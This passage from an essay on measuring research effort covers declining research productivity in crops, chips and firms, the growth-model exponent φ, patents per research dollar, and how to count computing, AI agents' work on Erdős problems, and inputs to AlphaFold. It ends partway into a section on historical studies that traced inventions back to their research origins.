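*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares growth in the yields of four American crops between 1969 and 2009 with spending on research. When only breeding and genetic engineering are counted as research, research productivity fell by 9.9% a year for corn, 7.3% for soybeans, 6.1% for wheat and 3.4% for cotton. When work on protecting crops, such as pesticides, is also counted, productivity fell by 6.2%, 4.4% and 3.3% a year for the first three crops but rose by 1.3% a year for cotton. Whether cotton research was getting harder therefore depends on whether crop protection is included. Clancy points out in *Innovation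 gets (mostly) harder* that for long periods research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant while yields kept growing at the same pace.

Bloom and colleagues' medical results are weaker evidence because of the problems with using counts of papers and trials to measure research effort. Of the diseases they studied, breast cancer had the steepest falls in research productivity, 6.1% a year if we measure effort by papers and 10.1% if we measure it by trials. For new drugs, research productivity fell 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. For cancer, it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find at first and harder later. Someone estimating the difficulty of problems in a young field therefore can't assume that ideas there are already getting harder to find.

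Case studies may be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also studied the accounts of publicly traded American companies since 1980. They couldn't measure a company's ideas directly, so they used growth in its sales, stock market value, employment and revenue per worker. For the 469 firms they could follow over three decades, the number of effective researchers rose 3.8-fold and sales growth per researcher fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity was roughly constant in fewer than 5% of these firms and rose in about 12%.

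The company data are the least convincing part of the study. Sales can grow or shrink for many reasons besides research, and companies tend to grow quickly when young and slow down as they mature. That slowdown would look like declining research productivity even if new ideas were as easy to find as ever. Bloom and colleagues also left out any decade in which a firm shrank. When they checked this by counting every growth rate below 1% as 1%, the sample doubled to 986 firms and research productivity still fell by about 10% a year. This check addresses the omission of shrinking firms, but not the slowdown as firms mature. Clancy thinks the company data wouldn't be very convincing alone, though he finds them more persuasive alongside the case studies.

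### Germany, China and other countries

The American results could be peculiar to the United States, which grew unusually fast after the Second World War and may have returned to normal. Boeing and Hünermund repeated the company analysis for Germany and China in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020).

A German study used a national survey of firms from 1992 to 2017, which covers many small companies. Only 230 to 1,317 firms, depending on the measure, had answered often enough to be useful. Research productivity fell on all four measures, by 2.4% to 7.8% a year. The average decline was 5.2% a year, close to the American rate, so productivity halved about every 13 years. Most of the decline came from larger firms with big research budgets.

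Research productivity at Chinese companies listed on the stock market fell by an average of 23.8% a year between 2001 and 2019, halving every three years. This is probably weak evidence about how hard ideas are to find. The number of effective researchers at these firms grew by 21% to 24% a year, and productivity could have held steady only if sales growth had accelerated at a similar rate, which no company could have achieved. Firms that are catching up can also grow by copying others' discoveries, and have to do more research of their own as they run out of things to copy. In the most recent decade the fall was only 7.3% a year, which Boeing and Hünermund take as a sign that China is approaching the research frontier.

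Better record-keeping could exaggerate the Chinese figure too. Bloom and colleagues warn that if early records miss some research that later ones include, effort will seem to grow faster than it did. The share of listed Chinese firms doing research rose from 40% in the first decade to 91% in the second, but some firms may have just started reporting research they were already doing.

Evidence from other countries and industries is more mixed. Clancy describes a working paper by Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) that found research productivity fell between 1996 and 2015 in manufacturing in Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Results for information services varied, and in Germany research productivity in that sector was higher at the end of the period than at the start. Clancy also describes a master's thesis by Besiroglu (2020) on machine learning, which measured effort by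 the number of people publishing on each topic. In computer vision, effort rose about tenfold, but progress didn't visibly speed up on the 56 measures used. Some of those measures are accuracy scores, which can't exceed 100%, so gains per researcher on them were bound to shrink eventually.

### Percentage gains and absolute gains

All these results depend on what counts as a step of progress. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. They call this definition convenient and admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on the study, asked why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

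Clancy illustrates the objection with cooks who each invent one new recipe a year. A cook's new recipe adds 10% when there are 10 recipes and 1% when there are 100. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has then fallen tenfold, even though inventing a recipe is no harder than it was.

He replies that steadily better equipment should let a constant number of researchers sustain percentage growth, and that people are used to percentage growth and want to know what it takes to sustain it. The first point is also the argument for dividing spending by a wage. These are good reasons for economists to use percentages, but they don't settle what someone estimating the difficulty of a particular problem should do, so it is worth redoing the calculation in absolute terms.

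The absolute gain per researcher is research productivity multiplied by the level already reached. Chips had about 3 million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, so although research productivity fell 18-fold, each effective researcher was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip as in 1971. Progress in chips therefore became harder if measured in percentages but easier if measured in absolute numbers. In the American economy, progress became harder by both measures. If total factor productivity grew by 1.5% a year, it tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, and the absolute gain per researcher still fell about 14-fold.

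### The exponent φ

Jones's growth model, which has already come up in connection with duplication, summarises this difference in the exponent φ. With λ set to 1, and with S for the number of effective researchers, it is:

growth rate of A = α × A^(φ−1) × S

Multiplying both sides by A gives the absolute gain, α × A^φ × S. If φ is 1, research productivity stays constant as A rises. If φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more in absolute terms as A rises, but a smaller percentage. If φ is 0, each adds the same absolute amount. If φ is negative, each adds less in absolute terms as A rises.

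Bloom and colleagues report β, which is 1 − φ, and estimate it by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in A. For chips, β is 6.8/35, or 0.2, so φ is 0.8. For the American economy, β is 5.1/1.5, or 3.4, so φ is −2.4. In the company data over three decades, φ is between −0.8 and 0.1, so on average each researcher added a roughly constant or slightly shrinking amount.

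The exponent also measures how difficulty rises. The model implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ) times as many researcher-years as the one before.

| Case | Growth in A per year | Change in research productivity per year | φ | Cost of a doubling compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 35% | −6.8% | 0.8 | 1.15 times |
| American economy | 1.5% | −5.1% | −2.4 | 11 times |
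| Wheat, broad count | 0.9% | −3.3% | −2.7 | 13 times |
| Corn, broad count | 1.4% | −6.2% | −3.5 | 23 times |
| Cotton, broad count | 1.4% | +1.3% | 1.9 | 0.5 times |

Research productivity fell faster each year for chips than for the economy as a whole. Each doubling took only 15% more research than the last, but the industry got through more than 21 doublings in 43 years. Bloom and colleagues argue that demand for better chips grew so quickly that it was worth paying for rapidly growing research, and that this growth pushed research productivity down. The crop figures for each doubling are extrapolations, because corn yields rose only about 1.7-fold over the period.

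If φ stays below 1, steady growth requires ever more researchers. In the model with φ at −2.4, growth would fall from 1.5% to 0.75% a year in about 20 years if American research effort stopped growing.

The value of φ for the whole economy is much less certain than the table suggests, partly because it depends on λ. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 and note that other values change the size of the fall in research productivity but not its direction. With λ at 0.5, the fall shrinks from 41-fold to about ninefold, and φ rises from −2.4 to about −1.

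Some of the measured fall in research productivity may also come from research with other aims. Clancy considers whether crop scientists now spend more of their time on things that don't raise average yields much, such as drought resistance or reducing the need for pesticides. Corn research grew 6-fold to 20-fold, so the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% for research productivity to have stayed constant. He thinks the share probably did fall, but by much less, which seems right. For chips, the share aimed at transistor density would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%.

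### Patents per unit of research

Fort and colleagues question whether growth is a fair measure of ideas. Firms have to develop, sell and spread an invention before it raises anyone's output, so growth can slow even if researchers find ideas as easily as before. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk article that supports their view, gives the example of improved seeds that farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or think them risky. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would record a fall in research productivity, even though plant breeders had produced better seeds.

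Fort and colleagues used 45 years of patent records for American firms to measure separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. In the 2026 version of their study, the average number of patents per unit of research input rose over the period. A given percentage increase in research went with the same or a larger percentage increase in patents over time. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship held fairly steady. However, the part of average firm growth not accounted for by patents fell. They conclude that the contribution of firms' innovation to growth has not diminished over four decades, and that something else has slowed growth.

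According to Asterisk, the 2025 version reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was 50% higher than in 1977, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. More trivial patents could produce the same result, so Fort and colleagues also looked at breakthrough patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977.

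Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. It cites a study by Decker and colleagues in which individual firms' productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. If that is the main cause, the number of researchers per unit of growth would rise even if research had not become harder.

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation because they are legal rights that vary enormously in value and that companies seek for many reasons. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that they can't be a good measure, because patenting soared while productivity growth slowed. It cites Anne Marie Knott's finding that company revenue per research dollar fell by 65% in 30 years. But this argument holds only if good ideas must lead to growth, which Fort and colleagues deny.

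A better objection is that each patent may now represent a smaller idea. Fort and colleagues found a steady relationship between growth in patents and growth in productivity, but this doesn't show that one patent is worth as much as it used to be. If patents in general began to represent smaller ideas, every firm would grow more slowly than expected from its patents, which would look just like a slowdown with causes unrelated to patents. Fort and colleagues also found that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. Asterisk interprets this as companies getting smaller rewards for better technology, but smaller ideas would have the same effect. The increase in breakthrough patents is evidence against the smaller-ideas explanation, provided that the text comparison identifies important ideas and not just crowded fields in which many later patents use the same vocabulary.

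The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues accept that they measured how hard it is to sustain growth, and they mention causes other than a shortage of good ideas. For example, established companies may have shifted to defensive research that protects their market position. Such research could easily produce more patents and less growth, which would fit both sets of results.

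Weak markets can't explain the chip results so easily, because transistor counts measure what engineers managed to put on a chip and don't depend on less productive firms losing customers. Fort and colleagues' work therefore seriously challenges the national and company figures as evidence about ideas, but it is a much weaker challenge to the evidence that doubling chip density takes far more researchers than it did in 1971.

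### Comparing researcher-years from different eras

A researcher-year in 2026 probably produces less percentage growth than one in 1930, but that doesn't mean it achieves only a forty-first as much on a given problem. Researchers in the 1930s and the 2000s worked on different problems, and the later ones may have been harder. Modern researchers would almost certainly solve a 1930s problem faster, because they have computers, modern instruments and everything published since. Dividing modern effort by 41 would therefore treat the difficulty of the problems as a decline in researchers' ability.

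Better tools and harder problems therefore need separate adjustments, which work in opposite directions. Because tools have improved, a researcher-year in the past achieved less than one would today on the same problem. Nobody has a reliable figure for the difference, but if what one researcher can do on a fixed problem improves by 1.5% a year, the same rate as total factor productivity, a researcher-year from 1965 would equal 0.4 of one from 2026. Apollo's 58,000 to 380,000 researcher-years would then equal between 23,000 and 152,000 in 2026, so using the original figures would make an open problem look harder than it is.

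The same adjustment reduces the estimate of past effort on an open problem. If the number of researchers has grown at a steady rate g to its current level L, and their tools have improved at a rate τ, the total in today's researcher-years is L/(g + τ) instead of L/g. In a field growing by 4% a year, tools that improve by 1.5% a year cut the total from 25 years of work at the current level to about 18. This raises the yearly chance of a solution from 0.9% to 1.2%, if the upper bound is again 100 times the total. In a field growing by 20% a year, the total falls by only 7%, because most of the work is recent and used nearly the same tools as today.

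If problems get harder over time, the average effort spent on past ones underestimates the effort the next one will need. Chips are the clearest case, since each doubling of transistor count is a separate problem and the research effort it took is known. An estimate made in 2014 from the average of all doublings since 1971 would have been about a third of the effort the next doubling took, and one based only on the early 1970s would have been less than a tenth. When the effort for a series of similar problems follows a trend like this, extrapolating the trend is better than taking an average.

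The adjustment for harder problems doesn't apply to past effort on a single open problem, because the problem hasn't changed. It is also doubtful for one-off achievements such as Apollo and the classification of finite simple groups, which were not steps in a measured series. The growth statistics don't show that a comparable project today would be 8 or 41 times as hard. An estimator who believes that people tend to solve the easiest problems first can reasonably raise the upper bound for an open problem, but the size of the increase will be a guess.

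Using φ for both adjustments would count the improvement in tools twice, because the fall in research productivity already reflects the help researchers got from better tools. If tools tripled what a researcher could do between the 1930s and the 2000s, as 1.5% a year implies, the steps of growth became about 120 times as hard in 1930s researcher-years, rather than 41 times.

Neither adjustment counts the time researchers spend in training. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now receive their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams, apparently because there is more to learn before anyone can contribute. A count of researcher-years normally starts when a person begins doing research, so it leaves out any extra years of study. If one generation needed five years of training for a 30-year research career and the next needs eight, each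 researcher-year takes about 9% more total work than before, including training. That is small compared with the other two adjustments, but leaving it out understates recent effort.

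## Counting computing power and AI agents as effort

In most fields, computers need to be counted only as one of the tools that raise what a researcher achieves in a year. AI research is different because it spends so much on computing. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that computing makes up 59% to 75% of research spending at the leading AI companies, so counting only staff would miss most of what these companies put into research. AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by itself using tools such as a code editor, now also do some of the staff's work.

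### What to measure

The easiest figure to find is the computing used in a single training run, the calculation that produces a finished model. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. But the size of the largest run doesn't measure cumulative effort, which is the total across all runs. The largest run is a suitable measure only for problems that need one big enough run and can't be solved by ten runs a tenth the size, much as some problems need one good enough person.

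A field's total computing power is harder to find. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated it from American investment in computers and the processing speed a dollar could buy, assuming that AI research used a constant share. They doubted this assumption because the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, rose from 3% of that investment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Counting just AI chips doesn't solve the problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

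Even within one company, it is unclear how computing is split between experiments and training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training that year. The two ratios of research to training differ by a factor of 27, probably because the first estimate counts any training that didn't end up in a product as an experiment.

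Spending is the easiest measure of computing to compare with wages. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but these totals include the computing used to serve customers. Epoch AI could separate out research computing at only three companies. A dollar also buys more computing every year. If an experiment needs a fixed number of calculations, an estimator should count calculations instead of dollars, just as a construction price index is suited to adjusting the cost of a tunnel.

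All these measures grow so fast that earlier work makes up very little of the total. If a field's computing grows 4.4-fold a year, the latest year accounts for 77% of all the computing it has ever used, compared with 4% of all the work ever done in a field whose staff grows by 4% a year. A problem that people have failed to solve for 50 years can therefore look as if they had barely worked on it until recently. This affects any forecast that measures effort in computing, as one version of Davidson's does.

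### When computing is effort

Computing power counts as research effort when having more of it would get the problem solved sooner. A laptop makes a historian faster, but a second laptop would not help, so only the historian's time counts. An AI researcher whose idea needs a month on 1,000 chips has to wait if the chips are busy, so the computing counts as well as the researcher's time.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of computing at AI companies: training the final model, running experiments, and running finished models, including agents that do research. If the problem is to find better algorithms, the experiments and the research agents count as effort, while the final training run only applies the result. If the problem is to build a system with a certain ability, the final training run counts too. Similarly, the uranium plants count as effort if the Manhattan Project's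 problem was to produce a bomb. An estimate that includes computing as effort should not also adjust researcher-years for better computers, because that would count the same machines twice.

### Why computing and people don't simply add

Suppose a laboratory pays 100 researchers and spends the same amount on computing. Calling this 200 researchers makes sense only if computing can replace people at that price, however much of it the laboratory already has. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that keeps its costs down will raise its computing per researcher by σ%. Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs like this:

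research effort = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is research computing, L is research labour and γ is the weight on computing. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1 they are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens if γ is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and only computing grows.

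| σ | Effort with 10 times the computing | Effort with 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of σ matters little for small changes but a great deal for large ones. At 0.7, no amount of extra computing would raise effort much above five times its starting level. That value is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. An Epoch AI post quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* offered it as a rough guide because there was no good estimate for AI research.

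### Estimates for AI research

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes computing and people good substitutes.

They then redefined the computing input as the number of experiments each company could run near the size of its latest models, because testing an idea for a larger model takes a larger experiment. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages still became a smaller share of spending. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

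Neither estimate is very reliable. They rest on 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing over time, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. It also puts training computing on both sides of the second calculation, so the calculation's very close fit to the data is weak evidence that it is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

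Other evidence is also mixed. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing to find, which suggests that computing and human labour are complements. A comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that they are not strong complements. Computing for experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human labour by three or four. If they were strong complements, most of the extra computing would have been wasted, unless computing was the scarce input at the start. This argument is weaker if experiments had to grow along with the models.

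Many analysts avoid the question by setting σ at 1, which leaves only the weight γ to choose. Douglas and Verstyuk set γ at 0.20 because payroll is about 80% of the value added by American research organisations. With that weight, doubling computing power every two years doubles output every ten years, about as fast as AI papers and patents have grown. Ho and Whitfill use 0.67, based on AI companies' spending. Ten times as much computing power multiplies effort by 1.6 with the first weight and by 4.7 with the second.

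An estimator who needs only the growth of effort can do without an exchange rate. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies buy inputs in the cheapest effective mix, then

growth of effort = sum over inputs of (share of spending × growth of that input)

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply that its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Effort then grew 3.2-fold a year if computing has a share of 0.67, and 2.6-fold if it has a share of 0.20. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental computing both grew threefold, so effort also grew threefold whatever the shares.

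Agents may disrupt this calculation. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running these models internally. There is also no suitable price index for adjusting total research spending for price changes, since computing gets cheaper while wages do not. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track computing's share of their research spending, which would be simple accounting. They would still need to separate the cost of running agents from the cost of training.

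### The FrontierMath Erdős problems

Records of effort on open problems rarely include the failures, but one that Epoch AI published in September 2026 does. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, chose them from 652 as the most interesting and difficult.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the test. An agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. It had one attempt at each, which ended when it succeeded, spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved five in all:

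| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, but the successful ones cost only about $4,600, or 2% of the total. The cost per solution is a few hundred dollars if we count only successful attempts, about $10,000 if we divide the original test's budget by its two solutions, and $44,000 if we divide all the spending by the five solutions. Companies that announce a solution usually don't disclose their failed attempts, so a reference class built from announcements would contain figures like the lowest of these three.

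The repeated successes also test the threshold model, in which each problem has one fixed difficulty. Astra's cheapest solution to problem 74 cost about a sixth as much as its most expensive one. Luck that changes the cost this much matters little if we know difficulty only to within several factors of ten, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, but it would make comparisons between problems of similar difficulty unreliable.

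Failed attempts are harder to interpret, because separate attempts can repeat the same ideas and so don't add up to one long effort. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 conjectures that it didn't solve, between two and five on each. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that its 12 solutions to problems 1, 74 and 126 contained only seven distinct arguments.

Those failures also didn't show that the conjectures were out of reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. So at least 12 conjectures that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's tests were solved within two months. The list gives no costs for the solutions found outside those tests, so we can't tell whether they came from better models or from more spending.

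Dollars are also an unstable unit of effort, because the cost of the same work changes with prices. Epoch AI didn't yet know Astra's prices during the test, so it calculated spending at an older model's prices. The true prices were about twice as high, so attempts that hit the $300 limit actually cost $545 to $572. The published cost of about $20,000 for the original test matches the intended budget, but at the true prices the failed attempts alone cost about $36,000.

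Even an accurate cost would not equal the difficulty D, because it covers only the last stage of the work. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Astra could draw on earlier mathematicians' results, including an offline library of 476,000 papers. The cost also leaves out Astra's training, but it includes writing the proof in Lean, and a Lean version can be far longer than the original proof. After an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem in 18 pages, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

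### Three ways to count an agent's work

We can convert an AI agent's work to researcher-years using its running cost, the time a person would have needed, or the human output it matches. These methods can give very different totals, as they do for Problem 1, which asks how tightly we can pack a set of whole numbers if no two of its subsets have the same sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about the limit.

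Running cost is the simplest measure, since we can divide it by a wage like any other spending. If the graduate wage is about $133,000 in 2026, the cheaper solution comes to 0.003 researcher-years, or six hours of a graduate's pay, although the agent worked for 27 hours. The more expensive solution comes to 0.01 researcher-years.

Nobody has published an estimate of how long a person would have needed, but past failure allows an indirect estimate. Suppose, as a guess, that since 1931 mathematicians had given the problem the equivalent of one person working a twentieth of the time, or about 4.8 researcher-years. With an upper bound of 100 times that effort, the log-uniform prior gives an even chance that they would have solved it within another 43 researcher-years. Someone who happened on the right idea might have needed only months.

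We can count effort by its results. Bloom chose problems that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. If such a paper takes one or two researcher-years, the range given earlier for ordinary papers, then each solution counts as one or two researcher-years.

| Way of counting | Researcher-years for problem 1 |
|---|---|
| Running cost of the two successful attempts | 0.003 and 0.01 |
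| Results, as one good paper | 1 to 2 |
| Human time, judged from past failure | 43 |

The largest figure is about 14,000 times the smallest. Better data would narrow this gap, but part of it is real, because an agent can be much cheaper than a person at the same task.

The choice of measure matters even more for an open problem, because the count has to include failures. Counting by results gives failed attempts no weight. A typical unsolved conjecture in Epoch AI's tests received about three attempts at roughly $1,100 each. Counted by running cost, that is 0.025 researcher-years, which barely changes a total that includes decades of human work. The threshold model needs human time, but that is the hardest measure to estimate. If every copy of a model tends to miss the same idea, we learn less from 100 failed copies than from 100 failed mathematicians.

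AI companies have tried to measure how much agents add to their own research, and the results vary widely too. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers by METR, an AI evaluation group, and of about 4 times at Anthropic. Anthropic also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For a staff of 1,000, these gains would equal the work of 400 to 1,000, 3,000 and 7,000 extra people, respectively. The last figure is based on measured output, but it is probably the least reliable because agents may write longer programs than people do.

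All these figures also depend on which tasks agents can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. If every project needed all the tasks in fixed proportions and agents did nine-tenths of them for free, people could concentrate on the remaining tenth, and research would go ten times as fast. Adding a million more agents would not speed it up further, no matter how many researcher-years we estimated from their running cost or typing speed.

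Until there are better ways to convert agents' work to researcher-years, it is safer to record that work separately, along with the model, the amount of computing, its price and the number of failed attempts, and to give any estimate in researcher-years as a range. The same applies to agents that work on AI alignment.

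## Crediting work from adjacent fields and general tools

The AI agent that settled five of Epoch AI's Erdős problems could consult a library of papers that people had written over many decades, mostly for other reasons. Every solution draws on earlier work like this, and an estimator has to decide how much of it to count. That decision is part of the boundary rule, and it can change a total far more than the choice of wage or talent weight.

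### The effort behind AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure the shape, usually with X-rays, but the work is slow and expensive. For about fifty years, biologists looked for a way to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids alone. From 1994 they tested their methods in a contest every two years, predicting shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program by the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the contest's proteins about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. According to *A practical guide to FAIR data management*, AlphaFold still often does badly on some kinds of protein, such as antibodies, but many biologists accepted that DeepMind had solved the problem for single proteins.

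DeepMind's own team was small. Its main paper on AlphaFold has 34 authors, and the company started work on proteins in 2016. If all 34 had worked on nothing else from mid-2016 to the end of 2020, they would have supplied about 150 researcher-years. The team grew over time, so the true figure may be half that. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* gives DeepMind's total expenses as £595 million, of which AlphaFold cost only a fraction. Dividing the whole sum by the graduate wage gives about 7,000 researcher-years, which is far too high to be a useful ceiling.

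The groups that tried and failed count too. If we guess that a hundred other groups, with two full-time researchers each, worked on prediction for the 26 years from 1994, they add 5,200 researcher-years.

AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which biologists deposit the structures they have measured. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page by the archive's American data centre, estimates that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $20 billion, assuming $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures. A newer RCSB PDB estimate is more than $23 billion. Both figures include structures added after April 2018, when AlphaFold's training data ended. The archive then held about 139,000 structures, which would cost $13.9 billion at $100,000 each, not far from the $12 billion that analysts at Rutgers University estimated in 2017. Dividing $13.9 billion by the 2018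 graduate wage of about $102,000 gives 136,000 researcher-years.

The assumed price per structure is the weakest part of this calculation. Pacific Standard's *Protein Data Bank Deposits Are Life’s Building Blocks* gives an average of $50,000 to $250,000, which would put the total between 68,000 and 339,000 researcher-years. Some structures became cheaper to measure as techniques improved, so replacing the archive today would probably take less work than building it did.

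A headcount gives the central estimate some support. According to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, more than 60,000 structural biologists have deposited data since 1971. If their number grew in step with the archive, about 40,000 had done so by early 2018. The central estimate then comes to a believable 3.4 researcher-years each, including the cost of their equipment. Using the archive's own running costs instead would greatly understate the effort. *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* puts the cost of preserving the data at about 1% of the cost of determining the structures, or only about 1,400 researcher-years.

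AlphaFold also needed modern machine learning and the chips to run it. If we guess that 20,000 people were doing full-time machine learning research in 2020, and that their number had been growing by 20% a year, dividing 20,000 by 0.2 (L/g) gives 100,000 researcher-years. If we extend Ricón's figures for TSMC and the equipment makers backwards and forwards at the same growth rate, chips add about 220,000 researcher-years by 2020.

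| Work included | Researcher-years added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's team | 150 | 150 |
| Other groups working on prediction | 5,200 | 5,400 |
| Protein Data Bank | 136,000 | 140,000 |
| Machine learning | 100,000 | 240,000 |
| Chips | 220,000 | 460,000 |

The last total is about 3,000 times the first, and it is still incomplete. For example, AlphaFold also used four large databases of protein and gene sequences, and the biologists who filled the Protein Data Bank relied on decades of physics research.

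### Tracing weapons and inventions backwards

In the 1960s two American government agencies wanted to know which research had led to useful technology. They started from finished products and traced the ideas in them back to their origins.

The Department of Defense began Project Hindsight in 1965. Its final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covers 20 weapon systems and other equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a howitzer. Teams of the department's scientists and engineers compared most of the systems with their predecessors and looked for new science or technology. They traced each new idea back to whoever had thought of it by asking its users where they had got it, then asking those people the same question, and so on. They counted "Events", each a short piece of work in which somebody had a new idea and showed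 that it was feasible. The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 Events.

Of these, 91% were research in technology and 9% in science. The teams found very little evidence that recent undirected research, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, had improved weapons.

The method was fairly repeatable. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately, and the team that investigated more Events found about 90% of the other team's. But even the larger list contained less than an estimated 70% of the possible Events. For the project as a whole, the teams thought they had found between a third and a half. A total based on their list would therefore need to be doubled or tripled just to cover the work they were trying to count.

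The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a study of its own. IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, a material used in early computer memory
- the video tape recorder
- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
- matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen solid

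In all five cases, the innovation originated in research with no practical mission. Such research made up about 70% of the events in TRACES. Research with a practical mission made up about 20%, and development the remaining 10%.

### How the look-back period changed the answer

Hindsight covered only work done between 1945 and 1963, whereas TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. This matters because research without a mission tends to come early. In TRACES, it peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. By 20 years before the innovation, 70% of this research had been done, compared with 38% of research with a mission.

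By these figures, if TRACES had counted only the last 20 years before each innovation, and all the development work fell within them, the share of research without a mission would have dropped from 70% to about 48%. With a ten-year window it would have been about 37%. Hindsight's window was often that short. For example, development of the Bullpup missile began in 1954, so the teams could look back only nine years from that point. In Hindsight's own data, some undirected research had taken 20 years or more to reach a weapon, longer than the study's entire window.

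The window explains much of the disagreement but not all of it, since 37% is still far above Hindsight's 9%. Hindsight also compared new systems with old ones, so it left out any knowledge that both had used. Its report notes that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, if counted, would far outnumber the Events. It warns that the findings support no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research. Each study's headline result suited the agency that paid for it, which is a reason for some caution about both.

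A decade later Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied a similar method to medicine. They had specialists choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years, and traced the research behind them to 529 key articles. In a 1976 paper in *Science* they reported that 41% of these articles described work that had no clinical aim at the time. Their result depends heavily on which articles they and their advisers considered essential, just as Hindsight's result depends on which Events its teams noticed.

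### Public money behind drugs and vaccines

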